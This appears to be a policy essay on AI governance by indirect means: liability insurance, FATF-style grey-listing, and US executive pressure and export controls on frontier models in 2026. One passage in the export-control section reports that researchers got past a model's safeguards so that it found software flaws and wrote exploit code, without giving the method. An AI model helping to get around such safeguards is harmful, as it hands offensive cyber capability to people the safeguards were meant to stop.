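Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that orders repairs for landlords. A safety certificate would cost $45,000 a year. Without it, the firm can buy insurance with a $1 million limit for $60,000 a year. With it, the firm could buy a $5 million limit for $50,000 a year. The agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $4 million claim.

The certificate saves $10,000 in premiums. It also protects the firm from the $3 million in losses that the smaller policy would not cover, and that protection is worth $15,000 a year on average. The total benefit of $25,000 is $20,000 less than the cost, so the firm doesn't buy the certificate.

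Then a large landlord requires its suppliers to have $5 million of cover. If the landlord's business earns the firm more than $20,000 a year in profit, the firm will get certified. The insurer could get the same result by cutting the premium by a further $20,000, but it can afford this only if the certificate prevents enough claims.

A poorer firm has less reason to comply. If it has $500,000 of assets, it can't lose more than that in a lawsuit, so the higher limit is worth only $2,500 a year to it. It would need at least $32,500 of extra profit to justify the certificate, although its agent is just as dangerous to tenants.

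### Evidence from fires and boilers

The best examples of insurers improving safety are old. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his mill safer but could not get a lower premium. He and other owners formed a company to insure one another, and such companies inspected mills and turned away bad risks. In 1894 insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. According to Trout and colleagues, its mark became a condition of insurance and then, in many places, part of the law.

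Boiler insurers also sent inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined regular inspections with insurance, so it had a direct interest in finding a cracked plate before the boiler exploded. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance, because engineers also built better boilers and governments passed safety laws. Massachusetts, for example, introduced boiler rules after an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory there in 1905.

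The figures on workplace injuries have the same problem. Trout and colleagues credit insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. By then, states had also made employers liable for injuries and required them to insure their workers. Insurance may have worked well because legislators had already made accidents expensive for employers.

### Evidence from cyber insurance

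Cyber insurance is a closer comparison with AI, and its record is worse. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers paid for losses and helped customers limit their liability but did little to prevent attacks.

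Part of the problem is that insurers check a company's paperwork more than its actual security. A company can truthfully say it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that most insurers base premiums mainly on a customer's revenue and industry, so better security often earns no discount. Insurers could inspect more closely but fear losing customers to less demanding rivals.

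In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky of RAND and colleagues examined more than 100 cyber policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. Many insurers based the price on the customer's revenue or assets and adjusted it for the customer's industry. Only the more sophisticated pricing formulas included security controls.

Questionnaire answers can still help predict which organisations will have security incidents. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared hundreds of questionnaires with claims records. Organisations that said they had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident. Those that said they used multi-factor authentication for all important access were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. Marsh McLennan sells insurance services, and organisations that harden their systems may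 also be careful in other ways. The study doesn't show that insurance made anyone safer, because it didn't compare insured organisations with similar uninsured ones.

### Do insurers choose useful controls?

Insurers have a financial reason to require controls that work, because effective controls reduce the claims they pay and let them charge less than their competitors. If an insurer requires a useless control, it annoys its customers and still has to pay their claims. An ordinary auditor has much less to lose from a bad check. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes property owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements after their premiums rose.

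Insurers also see accidents across many companies. American anaesthesiologists used malpractice insurers' claims files to work out what was harming patients and how to prevent it. Trout and colleagues report that this helped cut deaths sharply, and premiums fell too. This is probably the most encouraging example for AI, because insurers and experts used records of real harm to choose the precautions.

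AI insurers have few records of past claims. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market and found that most answers reflected opinions "rather than data". Known losses vary enormously. One Canadian airline had to pay about C$812 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Models also change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

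A fault in one AI model can cause losses at many companies at once. Trout and colleagues say that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments. Suppose an insurer has 400 customers, each covered for up to $25 million, and 120 of them use the same model. If a defect in that model led all 120 to claim the full amount, the insurer would owe $3 billion. Certifying each customer's procedures would do little to prevent this, because the defect is in a model that the customers didn't build.

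Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures by these model suppliers until they can manage the risk. This is a sensible way for insurers to survive, but it removes their financial reason to prevent those failures. Limits on cover have a similar effect. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion, so it has no direct financial reason to pay for precautions against the larger accident.

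Price competition could also weaken the checks, as it did in cyber insurance. A company that dislikes AIUC's quarterly tests may prefer Testudo, although the two don't cover exactly the same customers.

Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, accepts much of this. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he argues that insurance could do the most good against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and competition do little to prevent them. But he expects the market to fall short unless governments require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own together, and forbid them to rely on a captive insurer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) adds that insurance probably won't work without liability, because developers have little to insure against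 if they don't have to compensate victims.

Insurers have the strongest incentive to prevent accidents that are frequent, measurable and likely to lead to a claim. An insurer has good reason to stop a customer-service agent from issuing wrong refunds. It has much less reason to prevent a harm whose victims can't prove who caused it, or a disaster whose losses would far exceed the policy limit.

### What insurance regulators review

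American states, rather than the federal government, do most of the regulation of insurance. Eleven states elect their insurance commissioners, and in most others the governor or a state body appoints them. State laws generally give them three jobs that affect AI cover, besides checking that insurers can pay their claims:

- Rates must not be excessive, too low to cover losses, or unfairly different for customers with similar risks.
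- Insurers must file many policy forms, and in some cases must wait for approval before using them. A regulator can reject wording that is misleading or breaks state law.
- Insurers must not misrepresent their policies or refuse claims without a reasonable investigation.

Insurance regulators don't usually test whether a required safety control works, ask who wrote the standard or tell insurers which business risks to accept. A firm that can't get cover because it lacks a certificate generally can't ask the commissioner to overrule the underwriter. State regulators adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, but it covers how insurers use AI in their own work, not the standards they impose on customers.

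Much AI insurance gets even less review. Businesses that can't get cover from ordinary insurers can turn to "excess and surplus" insurers, which are largely exempt from state review of prices and wording. Several sellers of AI cover work through Lloyd's of London, a major part of this market. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026), the head of CFC's American business said that AI and the limits of state regulation were pushing more risk into the excess and surplus market. The exemption lets insurers try new policies quickly, but it also means fewer officials check the conditions.

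Whether customers can challenge insurers under competition law can depend on whether the insurers acted together. Federal law partly exempts insurers from competition rules, which helps them share claims data and standard wording. In the 1980s, nineteen states accused insurers and the Insurance Services Office of conspiring to narrow general liability cover, partly by boycotting wording they disliked. The Supreme Court let much of the case continue in *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993) because the exemption doesn't protect boycotts. But if insurers independently adopt the same AI exclusion, a customer may have just as little choice and no competition case to bring.

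Legislators can overrule insurers. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer that cover again and promised to share the largest losses. A state could also require insurers to offer AI cover to companies that meet a public standard. But an insurer that expected to lose money on those policies could stop doing business in the state.

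## The Financial Action Task Force and pressure across borders

A legislature can overrule the insurers that work in its territory, but it can't order foreign banks to keep doing business with its country. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, owes much of its influence to this limit. No treaty makes its standards binding, yet almost every government has promised to follow them. Some researchers want to build a similar body for AI, which makes the FATF a relevant precedent even though it does not set AI safety rules.

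### A club of governments

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, founded the FATF in 1989, at first to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits. A year later the FATF published forty recommendations for national laws. It took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its recommendations to countries include making banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and finding out who really owns each company.

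FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". No parliament had to ratify it. Members still commit to implement the recommendations fully and to let others evaluate them. The FATF has had 40 members since Indonesia joined in 2023: 38 countries and territories, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. They decide by consensus, so any member, including China, the United States or Luxembourg, can block a new standard.

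Most countries have no seat on the FATF and belong instead to one of nine regional bodies, which require participants to comply with the FATF's recommendations. According to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), this network covers more than 200 economies, while the FATF's own staff in Paris numbered only 65. In 2005, the UN Security Council strongly urged all states to implement the recommendations but did not order them to.

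On Abbott and colleagues' scale of legalisation, the FATF's recommendations are fairly precise but low on obligation, like most technical standards. The FATF differs from a standards committee in what it does after publishing them.

### From a recommendation to a list

The process has seven steps, and a country can spend several years going through them.

1. The FATF's members adopt or revise a recommendation at a plenary meeting. They hold at least three a year.
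2. A team of about five experts evaluates a country's laws and how well they work. The team usually visits for about ten working days.
3. The country receives one of four grades on each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It also receives grades for effectiveness on eleven outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually prosecute money launderers. The plenary has the final say on the report.
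4. If the grades are poor, the country normally has about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the plenary can put it on the grey list and agree an action plan with it.
5. Foreign banks and investors become more cautious about the country.
6. The government changes its laws and enforcement to complete the plan.
7. Assessors visit again to confirm the changes, and the plenary takes the country off the list.

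The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. It also put Vietnam on notice for slow reforms, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

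A separate blacklist names countries that have made too little progress or don't cooperate. It contains Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on customers and transactions for Burma (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)).

The FATF does not call for these closer checks on grey-listed countries, but national regulators often nudge banks toward them. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to consider the grey list in their risk assessments while acknowledging that the FATF had not asked for extra checks. The US Treasury's financial crimes office likewise told banks in October to consider the FATF's position on listed countries. EU law goes further and requires banks to apply stricter checks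 to countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which mostly follows the FATF's.

Banks risk large penalties if they fail to stop money laundering. In 2012 HSBC paid US authorities $1.9 billion for failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money and for breaking sanctions. A bank that fears a similar penalty may drop a customer even if that customer is probably honest.

Suppose a New York bank handles dollar payments for a small bank in a country that has just been added to the grey list. The New York bank earns $300,000 a year from this work and used to spend $100,000 of it on compliance checks. The listing raises the cost of those checks to $350,000, so the New York bank closes the account. The small bank's customers now struggle to pay foreign suppliers. No official ordered the closure, and the listed country's government can appeal only to the New York bank, which would lose $50,000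 a year by keeping the account open.

Political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement". Zerden explains in a review of her book that a listed country can't effectively lobby the FATF to stop it, because the banks themselves choose to restrict business. Local banks and businesses then press their own government to pass the laws the FATF wants. Morse describes this happening in Thailand and the Philippines.

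### How much a listing costs

The evidence that banks and investors withdraw from listed countries is weaker than the FATF's reputation suggests. In Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), listing led international banks to move money away from the country. Her analysis of bank lending from 2010 to 2015 found a fall of about 15%, but missing data left only ten listed countries in the sample. With all 47 countries that the FATF listed in a similar period, the estimated fall shrinks to between 2% and 3% and could easily be due to chance.

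The most widely quoted estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which studied 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Of these, 28 had been on the grey list. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, such as a weak currency, so the researchers started with 2,842 possible control variables and used an algorithm to select those that best predicted capital flows or listing.

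They found that inflows of foreign capital fell by 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Both inflows and GDP are measured quarterly, and the figure doesn't mean that GDP itself fell. The estimate is 4.8% if the period counted includes one quarter on either side of listing, and 8.2% if it includes four. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from listing episodes, so a few unusual countries could have had a large influence on the result.

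*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, used more data and found a smaller effect. Its sample had 86 countries, including 45 that had been on the grey list. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, that is a loss of $325 million to $650 million in a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's main estimate.

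Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change in the quarter when the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Investors often know months earlier that a country is in trouble, so they could react before the announcement. The researchers think flows fell further that quarter because many banks' automated systems change a country's risk rating only when the official list comes out. After the FATF removed a country, flows recovered by only 40% to 70%, perhaps because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended.

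Other results are mixed. Kida and Paetzold review earlier research, some of which found no consistent effect on bank lending. A study of payment messages, however, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Banks also use many lists besides the FATF's and buy detailed information about individual customers, which tells them more than a country's status does.

A moderate cost seems more likely than a huge one or none, especially for poorer countries. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9% in advanced economies. But governments deciding whether to pass a law don't know the true figure either. A finance minister who believes that refusal will cost 7.6% of GDP is under as much pressure from the FATF as if that figure were correct.

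### Better laws, but not clearly less crime

The FATF is good at getting countries to change their laws. In Morse's analysis, its lists significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012.

The same report found much less success in practice. For example, 52% of the countries assessed had adequate laws for identifying company owners, but only 9% identified them effectively. A country can pass an ownership law within months, but training investigators and keeping accurate records take years. Governments also have a reason to stop making reforms once they have done enough to leave the list.

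Neither figure measures whether criminals launder less money. Zerden regrets that Morse's book doesn't test this, and Morse calls it a crucial subject for further research. Lagarda and Verastegui also caution that their results don't show whether laundering fell. They add that some payments may have moved to informal channels, including cryptocurrency, that their data could not capture. If so, a listing could make some money harder for officials to trace.

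### South Africa's race against the deadline

South Africa joined the FATF in 2003 and helped write many of the standards it later failed to meet. Evaluators visited in late 2019, and the FATF published their report in October 2021. The country received one of the two lowest grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations, which was enough to trigger a closer review. It also did poorly on all eleven measures of effectiveness. The FATF gave it a year to improve.

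The government took almost eleven months to bring its main bill to parliament, at the end of August 2022. The bill changed five laws, on trusts, nonprofits, companies, financial intelligence and financial regulation. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it in late December, along with a separate counterterrorism law. Parliament had less than four months for a long and technical bill, and most of the delay was the government's fault rather than the FATF's.

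Parliament still narrowed the bill in an important way. The original version would have required every nonprofit in the country to register with the government. Parliament's finance committee held public hearings and, after nonprofits objected, limited the requirement to organisations that give money or provide services abroad. Legislators could shape how South Africa complied, but they had little freedom to refuse. Nearly everyone in the debate assumed that the country would suffer if the bill failed.

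The laws came too late to keep South Africa off the grey list. The FATF listed it on 24 February 2023 with a plan of 22 actions, and the EU added it to its own high-risk list a few months later. Many of the remaining actions were about enforcement, such as investigating and prosecuting more of the serious cases. By June 2025 South Africa had substantially completed all 22. Assessors visited in July, and the FATF removed the country on 24 October 2025, 32 months after listing it.

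The FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in 2018. In 2020 the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected some of the bills the government had written to satisfy the FATF. That September the government called a joint sitting of both houses and passed them there while the opposition walked out. A parliamentary vote is therefore only weak evidence of democratic control. It also matters how long legislators had to consider the bills, whether they heard from the public, and whether they could change the text.

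### How the FATF reached cryptocurrency

The FATF's handling of cryptocurrency is the closest it has come to regulating a new technology, and this required no new treaty or organisation. In October 2018 its members amended Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to cover "virtual assets" and the companies that trade or store them. In June 2019 they adopted a detailed note requiring countries to license or register these companies and make them identify their customers. For transfers of more than $1,000 or €1,000, a company also had to send the names of the sender and the recipient to the company receiving the transfer.

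This last duty, the "travel rule", already applied to banks. Crypto companies objected that they often couldn't tell who controlled the receiving address and had no shared system for sending the names. The FATF took written comments on the most disputed paragraph for about six weeks and met industry representatives in Vienna, but it kept the rule. A US Treasury official held the FATF's presidency at the time and had made virtual assets a priority. The United States already applied a similar rule at home, so it had an interest in getting other countries to adopt one.

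The FATF issued detailed rules eight months after the amendment, but countries have been much slower to apply them. By April 2025, 40 of the 138 countries and territories assessed were "largely compliant" with the recommendation. Some countries had few or no crypto companies, and others lacked officials who understood the technology. At its June 2026 plenary, the FATF approved its seventh progress update on virtual assets and a report on decentralised finance, in which software handles trades without an intermediary company (FATF, 2026).

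A body that already has members, evaluators and a list of countries that fall short can extend its standards to a new technology within a year. That is encouraging for anyone who wants fast international rules on AI, but it should worry those who think legislators should decide how far such a body's authority extends. Governments agreed in 1989 to work together against drug money, and thirty years later their officials were writing rules for a kind of software that did not yet exist when they made that agreement.

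### Complaints about closed doors and distant rules

The public can read the recommendations and evaluation reports but can't watch the members debate them. Observer organisations such as the World Bank may attend open plenary sessions, while closed sessions are normally for members and regional bodies. The FATF publishes a summary of decisions rather than full minutes. A listed country can argue its case during the process, but no independent court can overturn the result.

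FATF answers to the ministers of its member governments, who have met every two years since 2022. At their latest meeting, on 17 April 2026, they agreed to focus on fraud and on implementing the standards in proportion to risk (FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026)). This is a real form of political control, but voters have only a distant influence on it, because few people choose a government for its finance minister's position on company ownership records.

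Elected representatives have occasionally intervened. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked a plan to take the United Arab Emirates, Gibraltar and others off the EU's high-risk list, although the FATF had already removed them from its own. The Parliament let a similar plan through in 2025. EU law lets the Parliament object to each change to the EU list, but most legislatures cannot object in this way when their country's banks adjust to a new FATF list.

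Countries without a seat have a stronger complaint, because they must follow rules that others wrote, and many have small financial systems that matter little to global crime. In response, the FATF agreed principles with the regional bodies that provide for their members to see each other's documents, including confidential ones (FATF, 2016). Since 2024 it has also invited a few non-members to its meetings as guests, starting with Senegal and the Cayman Islands. Guests can speak but, unlike members, can't block a decision.

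An October 2024 reform changed which countries are likely to be listed. FATF (2024) now focuses first on its own members, rich countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It will not normally pursue countries the UN classes as least developed unless they pose a significant risk, and it can give those it does pursue two years to improve instead of one. It expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, welcomed the attention to risk but wanted tougher standards for the big financial centres that still handle illicit money (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

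Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies among the countries on the FATF's grey list, which complicates the claim critics sometimes make that the FATF is an American tool. But the United States has never been on the list, even though evaluators gave it the lowest grade for company ownership rules in 2016. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting under it. A poorer country that did the same could expect serious trouble at its next evaluation.

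### What Recommendation 8 did to nonprofits

Recommendation 8, on nonprofit organisations, shows how a vague rule can do harm far from where officials wrote it. The FATF adopted the original version in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, describing nonprofits as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and telling countries to review their laws. Very few nonprofits have ever financed terrorism, but a government that wanted to control its critics could now say that an international standard required it to do so.

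In Turkey, for example, parliament passed a law in December 2020 on the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which the government presented as a response to the FATF. The law also let the interior minister suspend an organisation's leaders if they were under investigation for terrorism, a charge Turkish prosecutors have often brought against journalists and human rights activists. The FATF had not asked for this power. It still put Turkey on the grey list in October 2021 and told the government not to disrupt legitimate nonprofit work.

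After years of lobbying by nonprofits, the FATF removed the phrase "particularly vulnerable" in 2016. In 2021 it started a project on the unintended consequences of its standards, and in November 2023 it rewrote the recommendation again. Countries are now supposed to identify the small group of organisations at real risk and apply measures in proportion to that risk, and evaluators can mark a country down if its measures are too harsh.

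These were sensible changes, and they suggest that the FATF listens to organised criticism, but they took more than twenty years. A government that passed a repressive law under the old wording doesn't have to repeal it just because the wording has changed. South African nonprofits did better because their parliament was willing to hear them before the bill passed.

### An AI version of the FATF

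*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, is the most developed plan to borrow from the FATF. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. The organization would set minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI and check whether each country has suitable laws and enforces them. The plan also borrows from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

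Members would pressure uncertified countries through trade by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries inputs such as specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to get its own certificate. Each new member would then increase the trade that the remaining countries lose by staying out.

An international body that certified countries would not have to inspect thousands of companies, and each government could write its own rules as long as they met the minimum. The plan would also be more open than the FATF's method in one respect. Elected representatives could debate import and export bans because these are laws or regulations, whereas a bank can close a foreign customer's account without consulting anyone.

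The import ban is the weaker half of the plan. In 2023 it may have been possible to imagine a list of goods that "embody" AI. Today a factory might use AI to design its parts, write its software and answer its customers, and a customs officer cannot tell this from inspecting a shipment of washing machines. A strict ban would cover almost everything the country sells. Members would be reluctant to impose that on a large trading partner, and the partner would know it. The ban would also have to survive a challenge under world trade rules.

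Access to chips is a better equivalent of bank access, because the most advanced chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. A country that loses access can't easily buy equally good chips elsewhere, just as a bank can't easily replace the dollar.

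The United States briefly tried something like this alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and rivals such as China faced a near ban. Data centre operators could get more chips if they met security standards. No other country had agreed to the groups or could vote on them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

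No international AI body today has leverage comparable to the Financial Action Task Force's. Governments' AI safety and security institutes work together on testing methods, but their network can't penalise a country that ignores the results. Companies can decline to take part in the OECD's framework for reporting how they manage AI risks. The EU can fine developers and restrict their models, but only in its own market and under a law that its Parliament passed.

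A grey list for AI would not have the FATF's leverage on its own. Banks react to the FATF partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. A cloud company that rents computers to a customer in a country with weak AI laws faces no similar penalty in most places, so it has little reason to act on the list. National legislatures and regulators would first have to make such dealings risky, and that would be most of the work.

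An AI body would also need agreed standards to assess countries against. The FATF's members agreed on forty recommendations before they began listing countries, and their evaluators can check whether a country prosecutes money launderers. Governments have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before a developer should hold it back, or on how to test for that danger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It argues that countries could eventually check each other's large AI projects without exposing too many secrets, but that several of the methods still need development.

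The countries that could do the most damage would also be the hardest to pressure. Suppose an AI body lists two countries for failing to supervise their developers. One buys $2 billion of foreign chips a year and trains only small models. The other trains some of the most capable models in the world and makes most of its own chips. A chip ban could quickly force the first country to change its laws, while the second could carry on with less efficient hardware. If the second country were the United States, it would itself decide who gets the chips, because it controls much of the supply.

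## The White House accord of 2026 and binding by executive pressure

The United States can restrict foreign access to AI models as well as chips, and in June 2026 it used that power against one of its own developers. Ten days earlier, President Trump had created a voluntary programme for officials to examine new models before release. The two measures were not formally connected, but any company deciding whether to volunteer could now see what the government might do to it under other laws.

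Presidents have used this kind of pressure before. In April 1962 US Steel raised its prices, which was legal because Congress had not voted for price controls on steel. President Kennedy denounced the company in public, the Defense Department moved orders to rivals that had not raised prices, and the Justice Department opened an investigation. US Steel withdrew the increase within three days.

### Executive Order 14409

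Trump signed the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. An earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models, but Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the final version asked for only a month. Under the order, the review has four steps.

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
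2. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than that. News reports usually describe the period as a wait before public release.

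Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section on model review authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency that could already demand a licence under another law kept that power.

Trump cited the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as his authority but named no statute. He didn't need one to instruct his own officials, as long as developers were free to decline. The order sets no penalty for declining, and nobody can enforce it in court.

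Lawyers quickly doubted that the programme would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for legislators, raised the opposite worry, that the review would miss a danger if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find it. It suggested that Congress consider whether to make testing compulsory.

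### The export letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needed an export licence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreign people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

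The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. In it, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make the model find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw.

This probably didn't make Fable 5 unusually dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an Amazon analysis and also found no risk beyond those already posed by publicly available models.

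Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when foreign military intelligence might get hold of a product. Congress had therefore authorised export controls in general, but Mayer Brown found several reasons to doubt that they reached this far:

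- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its code or parameters, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export.
- A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't have that power yet.

Letters of this kind are fairly common for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It warned that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

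Refusing to obey would have risked the 2018 Act's penalties for wilful violations, which can reach $1 million in fines and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts export decisions from notice and comment and from most ordinary court review. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued anyway, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

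Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, though the better protected Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their tests.

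Trump had invited developers to do much of this voluntarily four weeks earlier. Anthropic might have done it anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and said that some of the commitments reflected that work. But it published the full list on the day it got its models back.

### Do releases now need government approval?

In June, two of them did so in practice. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI faced no known legal order, but on 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 administration-approved customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier. O'Brien reported that OpenAI did not think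 the model crossed the company's own risk threshold and objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

The word "request" is accurate, but OpenAI received this one while its main rival's models were offline by government order.

The evidence is much thinner after June. No published rule requires a developer to wait for permission. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Leading developers probably show officials their models early and have good reason to wait for an answer. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have held back any release since then.

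### A framework that only the companies could read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the review with developers. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies.

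Trump had classified the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, which is reasonable because a published threshold could help an adversary. He had not classified the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. The White House still hadn't done so a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

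Some of the framework's contents leaked. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source who said that neither state-of-the-art abilities nor national security risk was clearly defined. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a secure environment and limit its employees' access. This could be a valuable safety measure, since companies often use powerful models internally long before they release them. However, the public can't check whether the final text includes it or whether developers follow it.

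Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Small developers that wanted a different rule had no draft to read and no comment period in which to argue for one.

### "Morally binding" promises

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan under which the industry continues to regulate itself. Each company promised internal controls, its own risk reviews, outside audits and oversight by its board.

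Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Unlike a constitution, it has no court to interpret it. It set no dates or penalties, and nobody appears to have cited a statute for it. In these respects it resembles the voluntary commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

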